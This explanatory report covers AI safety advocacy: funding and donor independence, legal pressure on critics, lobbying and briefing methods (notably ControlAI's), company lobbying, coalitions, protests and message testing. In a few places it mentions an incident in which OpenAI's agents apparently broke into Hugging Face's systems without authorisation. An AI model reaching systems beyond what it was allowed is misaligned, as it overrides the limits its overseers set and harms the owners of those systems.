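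None of the group's own bills became law, and it had three edits accepted, one for every 135 meetings. Judging it this way is harsh, because it was mainly building relationships, but even a former employee who defended its work admitted that nobody really knew how much it had achieved.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed because it ran out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it, but the other large AI safety funders had not. CAIP's side argued that funders set too high a standard for advocacy, came mostly from research backgrounds and preferred projects with quick, visible results. People familiar with the funders blamed CAIP's own mistakes, saying it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical skills. Its leaders also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. A former CAIP employee at first blamed the funders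 but came to think that CAIP's mistakes mattered more.

That seems a fair judgement of why funders turned CAIP down. It doesn't explain why nobody funded a better-run replacement, and the former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing a bill of that kind. CAIP's status as a 501(c)(4) also made fundraising harder. Its donors got no tax deduction, and many foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes can't give to such organisations. The former employee estimated that this ruled out about 38 per cent of American giving.

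Any group that plans to wait for a crisis needs enough money to last until one arrives. CAIP's strategy was to have a bill ready for when a crisis made Congress willing to act. The crisis came in 2026, about a year too late for CAIP, and Schiff's MONITOR Act now proposes the same basic remedy as CAIP's bill, which is approval before release.

### Research or advocacy

Before CAIP closed, its executive director argued that funders should move money from policy research to advocacy. He estimated that the US had three researchers on AI governance for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. One informed guess is that direct advocacy received about 2.5 per cent of spending on AI safety, or $20 million out of $800 million a year. That figure is very rough because many grants are private.

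His main argument was that an executive who releases a model early gains much of the profit but bears little of the harm if something goes wrong. Researchers already understood this incentive well enough, he argued, and only political effort would change it. Good ideas also don't reach legislators on their own. He estimated that the average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, a figure that must be far too low now.

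The strongest reason for caution is that failed research usually just wastes money, whereas bad advocacy can do lasting damage. It can tie an issue to one party, or help pass a flawed law that Congress then leaves in place for decades. One critic argued that advocates had already turned Republicans against AI safety by working with the Biden administration on its executive order. CAIP's director agreed that pushing for a one-party order had been careless, but thought Republican opposition was shallow and that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. Later events mostly support him, since Republicans including Obernolte, Moran and Maloy have put their names to AI safety proposals.

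Some funders also worry that a weak group will use up legislators' limited time. CAIP's experience with Foster suggests otherwise, because he went on to attend other AI safety events. Another objection is that companies will adopt good safety techniques voluntarily, and that relying on this may be more likely to work than trying to outspend a very rich industry. That argument supports technical research, which CAIP's director also supported. He wanted to move money only from policy research.

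The right split of funding between research and advocacy depends on how much good the next dollar would do in each, which a staffing ratio doesn't measure. Three federal bills are under revision, so there is a strong case for paying people who can do both, such as researchers who can write a workable definition of "loss of control" and then persuade a bill's sponsor to use it. A charity could publish the analysis as research and count only the persuasion against its lobbying limit.

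### Independence from donors

The field depends on a few rich donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is largely funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is mainly funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president.

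Critics suspect that these ties make funders reluctant to support groups that pressure AI companies. Their concern is that funders who trust the companies will hire and support people who think the same way, though they mostly don't accuse anyone of greed. The evidence is mixed. Open Philanthropy didn't fund CAIP, but it did recommend a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has demanded compulsory independent audits. Tallinn's fund supported both CAIP and PauseAI, which wants a treaty banning superintelligence until it can be made safe. Donors with an investment in Anthropic therefore do sometimes fund campaigns for measures that Anthropic opposes.

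Money directly from a company is harder to defend. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. That is as much as the estimate for a year of direct advocacy. Anthropic then circulated a bill that safety advocates considered weak, and any group that relied on its money would have had an awkward choice about whether to criticise the bill. Gifts from employees are less of a problem because the company doesn't control them, but an employee with valuable shares still has a stake in its success.

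Publishing donors' names helps outsiders judge a group's arguments, but US law doesn't require most advocacy groups to do it. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025), only charities and political organisations generally have to report donors' names to the IRS, and among the groups described here, only the political organisations' lists are open to public inspection. A 501(c)(4) could voluntarily follow the EU rule, with a threshold lower than 10 per cent. But a donor list can't show whether the group dropped a demand because it feared losing a grant. A public record of the group's position on each bill, and a written rule that donors have no say over policy, would give outsiders more to check.

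A broad donor base makes it easier to survive the loss of one donor and shows legislators that the group has public support, but it takes a long time to build. Raising $1.5 million a year from people who each give $50 would take 30,000 donors. Small donors may prefer dramatic campaigns to careful work on definitions, so they too can reduce a group's independence. A more realistic early goal is to get no more than a quarter of the budget from any one donor, and to keep enough in reserve to be able to refuse a gift.

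### Subpoenas and legal pressure

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. The demands arose from its court case with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing its critics.

One target was Encode, which had co-sponsored S.B. 53 and filed a brief supporting Musk's side on the restructuring. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, while the bill was still before the legislature. The subpoena covered Encode's private communications about S.B. 53 and information about its funding. Encode said that Musk did not fund it, and refused to hand over the communications. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that it was normal to ask who was paying a group that had joined the case. That could justify the questions about funding,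 but it is much harder to see why the case required Encode's messages about a state safety bill.

The Midas Project, a very small watchdog group, received a subpoena covering its contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about OpenAI's restructuring. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers then refused to cover the group. A subpoena can harm a small group even if no documents are ever handed over, because the group may be unable to afford a lawyer and whistleblowers may stop contacting it.

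A group that already publishes its donors' names has less to fear from questions about funding, and a broad donor base can help pay legal fees. Neither protects private conversations with legislators or company employees from a subpoena. US courts sometimes protect them under a 1958 Supreme Court ruling that Alabama could not force the civil rights group NAACP to reveal its members, but a group has to go to court to rely on that ruling. Founders should therefore buy insurance and find a lawyer before they publicly criticise a large company. They should also delete old messages on a routine schedule and suspend deletion as soon as they expect a lawsuit, because destroying evidence after that point could get the group into far worse trouble than the subpoena.

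## Persuading lawmakers and officials

Even a well-funded group has to persuade someone in government to act. Direct lobbying consists mostly of dozens of similar meetings, followed by long email exchanges about a sentence or two of legal text.

### Finding the right person

Campaigners first need to know who can change the measure. For a bill in Congress, that is usually the sponsor's aide who handles it, and then the staff of the committee that will amend it. For a regulation, it is the official drafting the rule. Segerie (2026), who runs the French think tank CeSIA, estimates in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that about 100 people worldwide set the direction of AI policy, with perhaps 1,000 around them, including advisers, staffers and journalists. Segerie thinks campaigners who aim only at presidents and ministers will fail, because leaders mostly absorb the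 views of the people who brief them.

It also helps to know what each person has to answer for. A legislator with a large hospital in the district will ask what happens to patients if the government shuts down a model. A Commerce Department official who may have to defend a rule in court will want evidence for the rulemaking record. In Britain, anyone can search Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates, for what a member has said there about AI.

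Cold emails get more meetings than newcomers expect. García Martínez leads the parliamentary work of ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez describes starting with parliamentarians already interested in AI, which was slow, and then writing to everyone else. Busy members often ignored the first two messages but agreed to meet after a later one, and nobody got angry about the reminders. At the end of each meeting, García Martínez asked which colleague to approach next.

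### Making one request

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that one parliamentarian stopped a ControlAI briefing halfway through to ask what a single member could do about the threat. ControlAI now raises the next step much earlier in its briefings.

"Please support strong reporting rules for dangerous AI" would be a bad request on incident reporting, because any legislator can say yes and then do nothing. A co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act could fairly reply that the bill already has such rules.

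A good request for the same measure would be: "When the FRONTIER Act is reintroduced in January, will you ask for a sentence to be added to its definition of a critical safety incident? It would say that loss of control includes any case in which a model reaches a computer system without its developer's authorisation, even if no one is harmed." The campaigner would add that OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in this way in July, and that the state laws would probably not have required a report. The aide can forward the sentence to the drafters that afternoon, and the campaigner can check later whether it is in the bill.

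Campaigners have to ask for something the person has the power to do. A legislator who isn't on a relevant committee can co-sponsor a bill or write to the committee's chair. An official can't amend a bill but may later have to define its terms in a regulation.

The rest of the meeting should explain why the request matters, in words the legislator can repeat to constituents. García Martínez found that about 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians in the first round of briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI. When briefers said that AI might cause human extinction, members asked "How so?", so the briefers began instead with the 2023 statement on that risk and its signatories, who include Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. When some members answered that the companies were just advertising, the briefers pointed to scientists with no commercial interest and to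 employees who had given up shares in order to speak out.

Demonstrations can persuade officials more effectively than papers. CivAI, a non-profit, shows officials live examples of AI misuse and has testified before a Texas House committee on AI. An Arizona election security official who used its training tool told Pluribus News, in *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, that many more people said afterwards that they understood the threat. This is one user's impression, and a lawmaker who understands deepfakes may still not vote for a bill.

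### Draft text, sponsors, hearings and consultations

Legislative offices are short of time, so campaigners can help them by supplying finished text. ControlAI drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group also shared a draft with congressional offices in both parties.

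Opponents can attack a bill over who drafted it. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeated a claim that the Sanders bill "was drafted in London" and noted that ControlAI's backer, Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. The TIME article it quoted reported only that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one. A group that announces its role on the day a bill appears gives opponents less to uncover.

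A group should look for sponsors in both parties before anyone introduces the bill, because once one party has campaigned on a bill, the other rarely adopts it. Even after their gains in November, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to end debate. Campaigners can stress different concerns to different members, but García Martínez warns against changing the argument itself, since legislators tell each other what they have heard. In meetings with legislators, a member's background in computing or environmental policy mattered more than party.

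Many of the witnesses that committees invite have already helped their staff. A witness in the US House usually has about five minutes to speak but can submit a longer written statement, where any draft amendment belongs. British select committees publish calls for written evidence, and a useful submission can lead to an invitation to testify. A witness who doesn't know an answer should offer to send it in writing later, and then send it.

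Anyone can respond to a consultation. When a US agency proposes a regulation, it has to respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignores them. One comment that shows with evidence why a definition fails may therefore have more influence than a thousand identical letters.

Campaigners should start following up on the day of the meeting, sending the promised text and a reminder of what the office agreed to do. Without follow-up, a friendly meeting usually produces no action.

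### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI runs the best-documented AI campaign of this kind. It began contacting UK parliamentarians in late 2024, without any existing connections in Parliament, and asked them to sign a statement supporting binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement mentions extinction and describes superintelligent AI as a danger to national security. Staffers had said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

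According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff ran the outreach. Roughly half of the members who were not already supporters signed after a briefing, up from a third a year earlier. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, García Martínez reports, supporters began introducing colleagues and the campaign spread partly by itself.

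The two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose. They compared the campaign with eight others and placed it at or near the top for speed. The comparison changes if only MPs are counted, because the Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the two chambers and about 46 of them are MPs.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Duration | MPs per month | Parliamentary staff |
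|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Friends of the Earth, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10 to 20 |

ControlAI still did well, given that the other three campaigns were about subjects MPs already knew. Friends of the Earth also counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which an MP can sign with very little effort, but it did get the law it campaigned for.

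The conversion rate may also overstate the effect of the meetings, because members who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email, and there was no comparison group. The statement asked the government to keep a promise it had already made, so Labour MPs could sign without opposing their party.

The signatures led to further action in Parliament, including two House of Lords debates. In March 2026, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says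 no*).

At the end of November, Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. The campaign had briefed the Prime Minister's office, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes Burnham's concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The four guardrails it lists do not include a ban. The campaign may have made such a speech safer to give, but outsiders cannot measure that effect.

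ControlAI has repeated the method abroad with very few people. One employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, at which Andrea Miotti (2026) and several allies testified. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, over a similar period. The American campaign has so far resulted in a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which has no Republican sponsor even though ControlAI briefed both parties.

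### Officials who have never had the conversation

Segerie draws on two years of meetings with European governments and international bodies to rank policymakers on a scale. At level 0 they know that serious people see a big problem, at level 1 they are convinced of it, at level 2 they push for action, and at level 3 they push for it even to their own disadvantage. At least a third of the policymakers Segerie had met in international forums were below level 0. In Congress, by contrast, 40 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, though Segerie put only about three at level 3.

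Few of the written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI raised loss of control, either. A search for exact words in the 1,534 submissions found "cyber" in 518 and "takeover" in one. A reader objected to this method, had an AI model read all the submissions, and found 108, or 7 per cent, that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that the search was too narrow but found only about nine that discussed extinction or human disempowerment outright. The figure of 108 is the better guide to how many groups worry about control. On either count, a clear submission on the subject would have had little competition.

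Some groups deliberately avoid naming the risks. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" on AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission to another consultation because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. The cautious groups may have been right about those officials, and Segerie concedes that bluntness isn't always wise at a first meeting. But an official will later struggle to defend a rule whose purpose nobody explained.

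Segerie expects almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting and wants several independent groups to keep repeating the message. Even Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington, mostly led European officials to ask whether it was hype. Segerie admits an interest, since CeSIA does this work for a living. The account is also one person's impression of meetings with unnamed participants. It is useful as a warning that officials who run AI policy may not know the basics, but it can't show that more meetings would produce better laws.

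### Whether experts still count as neutral

Soon after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anton Leicht argued that this kind of expert briefing had stopped working in the major AI countries. In 2023, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Safety advocates gave them sound information and added their own warnings. Rishi Sunak's government set up an AI safety institute after such meetings.

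Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that by 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject, and an aide could learn with one search which side an expert had taken on California's S.B. 1047. In Leicht's view, advocates had become just another lobby, and a weak one, because voters agreed with them in polls but cared more about other things, neither party had adopted the issue, and the measures were too costly to pass quietly. Leicht also thought that renaming safety "security" would fool nobody unless the demands changed too.

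One reader cited the precedent of scientists who campaigned for a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. They relied on their expertise, and lost some of their standing when equally qualified scientists argued the other side. Another reader partly defended the change of name from "safety" to "security", arguing that "security" is about the harm others might do to a country, which moves governments more than the harm their country might do to others.

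Segerie's experience partly answers Leicht, since it suggests that many officials outside Washington have still not formed a first impression. ControlAI found the same among British parliamentarians, who were glad to be able to ask "silly questions". Segerie also reports that Dean Ball, who favours light regulation, met people in Delhi who dismissed AGI as an American idea, and changed some minds there with the help of a report. Segerie sees this as a reason to send advocates who are independent of American companies.

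Leicht was right about Washington, where people no longer see safety advocates as neutral. The advocates' political weakness has eased since then, because the events of 2026 gave both parties reasons to propose rules. Experts are now probably most useful when they can correct a definition in a bill at short notice, which helps an aide whatever the expert's reputation.

### What political scientists have measured

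None of these campaigns had a control group. A few studies of other subjects did, or followed enough cases to show what usually happens.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether money buys access. A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some local supporters about a bill. The supporters were both constituents and political donors, but each request described them, at random, as only one or the other. About 2 per cent of offices offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff when the supporters were described as constituents, compared with about 12 per cent when they were described as donors. The finding carries over well to AI, since the offices and the type of request are the same. However, the experiment measured only who came to the meeting, not what they did afterwards. A group without donors should expect to meet junior aides, who often do the drafting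 anyway.

Daniel Bergan studied a New Hampshire campaign in which supporters of health groups emailed randomly chosen legislators, urging them to support a ban on smoking in restaurants and bars. Legislators who received the emails were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote as the groups wanted. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, each representing only about 3,400 residents, so a few messages from constituents stand out. A member of Congress represents more than 700,000 people and receives organised emails every day. Voters also understood smoking in bars far better than they understand compute thresholds. ControlAI's experience suggests a much smaller effect. Its UK supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and their co-author credit with only five to ten signatures.

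Michael Joseph Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer ran four experiments with advocacy groups in two state legislatures, choosing at random which legislators the groups lobbied on a bill. The lobbying did not detectably increase support in any of the four. AI groups do something similar when they ask legislators for a vote. But random selection removes much of a lobbyist's skill, which lies in choosing the undecided member at the right moment. The experiments also tested only whether lobbying wins votes for an existing bill, and campaigners may achieve more by working with a sponsor who already agrees with them to reword a bill. In separate experiments, Zelizer found that legislators who received policy briefings became more willing to co-sponsor bills, and that colleagues who shared their offices were influenced too. That fits García Martínez's account of support passing from member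 to member.

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied lobbying in Washington by following 98 issues, rather than single votes, for four years each. They interviewed more than 300 people involved. Policy did not change on about 60 per cent of the issues, but when it did, it often changed a lot. The side with more money did not reliably win, mainly because rich and poor groups often fought on the same side. Defenders of the status quo had the advantage because they need to stop a bill at only one of many stages, and because attention soon moves elsewhere.

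This finding probably applies to AI better than the others, because the research covered many subjects and the obstacles in Congress remain. Inertia in Congress helps an AI company that wants no new law, since the company only has to delay. It now also helps campaigners in California, New York and Illinois, where laws exist and the companies need Congress to override them. However, the findings describe ordinary issues, and a subject may not stay ordinary when a prime minister, a pope or several chief executives are warning about it at the same time.

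Together, the studies make ControlAI's signatures look less impressive than the conversion rate suggests. They also make a strong case for spending time on wording and timing rather than on meeting more people.

### How the companies lobby

The companies use the same methods with far more staff. Alphabet paid for 111 federal lobbyists and Meta for 86 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter. At that rate, Meta would spend about $24 million a year, more than the rough estimate of $20 million for all direct advocacy on AI safety. However, much of Meta's lobbying concerns other matters.

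Specialist AI companies spend less but are catching up. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for the third quarter, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in Infobae's headline comes from a watchdog group and is higher than the sum of these three figures. Nvidia counts its spending by a different legal method, so the companies' figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

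Companies also get more meetings. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory cited by Segerie. UK ministers held at least 530 AI meetings with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025. In the technology department, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside industry had 28 in total. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments, because it had concentrated on backbenchers. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and a meeting doesn't prove influence. But officials who hear mostly from industry may come to see the companies' preferred wording as normal.

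In September 2026, OpenAI backed the part of the FRONTIER Act under which an independent organisation would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, though it did not endorse the whole bill. OpenAI also wants leading developers to write industry standards together, and has lobbied for protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action said that all the money was on the side of no regulation, according to Infobae, but OpenAI's support for the safeguards requirement shows that this was too strong.

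Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft provided for outside evaluators but would not have required them to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could act before a court reviewed the decision.

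The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The clause may have been a drafting error, but congressional offices had been reading it for some time before anyone outside could object, and everyone else often has to bargain from a company's draft. Amodei's public proposals in November were considerably stronger, so campaigners can now ask Anthropic to add them to its bill.

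### When a company is a useful ally

A company's support is most valuable when opponents say a rule can't work. Legislators find it hard to believe that audits would ruin the industry if OpenAI says it accepts them. A company can also correct technical mistakes in a draft, and may win support from legislators who would never meet a safety group.

A company usually backs duties it already meets or expects to meet, so a coalition that depends on its support may drop the clauses that would have changed its behaviour. Many companies will ask for preemption in return for their support, and a weak national rule that cancels stronger state laws could leave the public worse off than no federal bill. Opponents will call the result regulatory capture, as David Sacks did with Amodei's plan, and the charge is more damaging if a safety group has taken the company's money.

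Campaigners who work with a company are safest if they cooperate only on a named clause. They can ask the company for a public letter that identifies the section it supports and promises not to seek its removal later. The letter matters because federal lobbying reports name the bills a company discussed but not which side it took. A company could praise audits in a speech and tell a committee in private that the deadline is impossible, and its quarterly report would not disclose the objection.

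Campaigners should also decide before the first joint meeting which concession would end the partnership. For a group working on the FRONTIER Act, an obvious one is any return of the clause the sponsors removed in November, which would have overridden stronger state laws.

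## Coalitions, public campaigns and elections

A legislator who likes a safety group's draft still has to defend it to party leaders and voters, which is easier if people outside the AI field are asking for the same thing. Coalitions provide support from organisations that legislators already know. Public campaigns are meant to make more voters care, and election spending is meant to change who holds a seat or how secure incumbents feel in theirs.

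### What coalition partners can agree on

On 16 September 2026, while senators were drafting an AI bill, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets three minimum conditions for a federal framework: the government, not the companies, must have the power to set binding safety standards; independent outsiders must evaluate and audit advanced models; and federal law must be a floor that states can exceed.

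The signers included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, the children's media group Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Consumer groups usually campaign on present harms, but these signed a statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Other signers had to accept less than they wanted, because the letter lists whistleblower protection and child safety rules for chatbots only among "other important measures".

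It also omits anything the signers might have disagreed about, including compute thresholds, penalties, licences and a pause. That made it easy to sign, although no trade union did. But a senator could satisfy the first condition with a bill that lets an official write weak standards.

The campaign group Demand Progress gathered more than 130 organisations to sign a letter against the Great American AI Act, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. The June draft of the act would have frozen many state AI rules for three years. The signatories, including the service workers' union SEIU and the Center for Biological Diversity, argued that states were the only governments protecting people from AI, and that the few state laws were deliberately consistent with each other.

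These groups did not have to agree on what states should do with their freedom, which probably explains why the letter attracted over six times as many organisations as the September one. The draft's sponsors later narrowed the clause, and Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in place. But many others had also lobbied against the clause, and an election had taken place in the meantime, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

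Encode, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, built its coalition around the same fight. Sneha Revanur founded it at 15 as a network of unpaid students but struggled to turn their energy into results. Encode then looked for people who already had a stake in AI policy. It brought together safety researchers, mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, Hollywood actors and Nashville singers who feared voice cloning, and conservatives worried about family life. Each partner wanted to keep an existing state law or pass a new one. Tennessee, for example, has protected singers' voices from AI imitation since 2024.

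Conservative partners can also criticise a Republican White House in terms its supporters accept, which a safety researcher would struggle to do. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that the president needed to hear from religious Americans, workers and the child safety movement.

To stay together, the partners have to avoid discussing many of their differences. A rule for models above 10^26 FLOP does nothing about voice cloning, and some conservatives object to AI companions on moral grounds that an actor may not share. These differences could divide the partners if Congress offers a trade, such as strong rules for frontier models in return for overriding state chatbot laws. Safety groups might be tempted to accept, and the bereaved parents would have good reason to feel used.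 Encode has internal limits on what it will concede, but partners should also agree in advance whether they would reject a deal that protects only some of them.

Some safety advocates don't want a broad alliance. Anton Leicht has argued that a mass movement would be captured by simplistic ideas and muddy the policy debate, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, said that safety advocates and other critics of AI can't agree on the facts about some subjects, such as the water used by data centres. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, thinks critics of a mass movement underestimate the public. But Rogers says the climate movement holds together because everyone in it wants to limit warming, and doubts whether AI's critics can find an equivalent goal.

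### Protests, hunger strikes and open letters

PauseAI, which wants a treaty against superintelligence, forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI also opposes superintelligence but has used civil disobedience. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence.

Activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India also held hunger strikes in 2025. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week, told Transformer that a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. The strikers targeted the laboratories rather than governments. They got press coverage, but no laboratory stopped in response.

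An open letter is a cheaper way to campaign and can ask for something narrower. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed one from PauseAI UK to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of failing to keep its safety commitments. The letter concerned one promise and one model, so an MP could support it without taking a view on superintelligence. TIME, which broke the story, established that Google DeepMind had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. Several of the MPs who signed spoke in a parliamentary debate that December.

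Campaigners have found it harder to draw crowds. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, the biggest AI protest Britain had seen. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI's partner was Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and which wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town signed a petition against a proposed data centre and stopped it.

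The petitioners were opposing a building and could try to influence a local decision, while the marchers wanted something that no local body could grant. Campaigners on frontier models could narrow that gap by aiming a protest at a particular vote or legislator. PauseAI UK's leader cites British abolitionists as a model, but they needed 20 years to end the slave trade and three more decades to abolish slavery, which is too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030.

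### Choosing the opening message

Campaigners can begin with the risk of extinction, harm to children, job losses or the power of large companies. Several groups have tested which argument works best, and the extinction argument usually does badly with the general public.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and the person chose the most and least compelling. A simple score for a message in this kind of test is:

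score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

With those numbers, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose a message as the most compelling 1,400 times and the least compelling 700 times, it would score 0.2. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest.

The method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them important, but it doesn't show whether even the top-ranked message would get anyone to act. Three messages per theme is also very few, and one odd sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and three co-authors work for groups that campaign or advise on such messages, so they aren't neutral. In their own focus groups, people worried about their jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility and didn't connect the worry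 to politics.

Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between concern about AI and taking part in a campaign. The group's experiment, published in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

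| Test | Participants | Method | Did best | Did worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | 1,063 Americans | Repeated choices between messages | Jobs, then children | Existential risk |
| Social Change Lab, published March 2026 | 3,467 British adults | Random assignment to different harms | Environmental harm | Human extinction |
| Engagious, July and August 2026 | Conservative and liberal focus groups | Participants turned a dial as they listened | Present harms, then a real incident, then future risks | Warnings from AI executives, among conservatives |

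The last of these tests suggests that campaigners can start with a real incident and then move on to catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups run by a US opinion research firm. In July the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings about future risks no longer sounded like scaremongering.

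The firm also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and there was no control group, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. The participants' views on policy are at least as useful to campaigners. In the first round they supported all six proposed measures, including incident reporting and a kill switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but would accept specific rules. Some liberals doubted that officials could enforce them.

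Individual stories also help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia read about harms from AI. Stories about identifiable victims raised concern significantly more than statistics did.

As ControlAI's signatures suggest, extinction can still be the right opening topic for a half-hour meeting with a legislator, because the legislator has time to ask questions. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that talk of catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate problems.

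A campaign's opening message also affects which law it can ask for. People recruited through concerns about jobs may reasonably wonder what the FRONTIER Act would do for their jobs, and a legislator could satisfy them with a retraining grant. Campaigns that recruit on child safety have the same problem, but less severely, because a parent who learns that developers can't reliably control a chatbot may see why a more powerful model is worrying.

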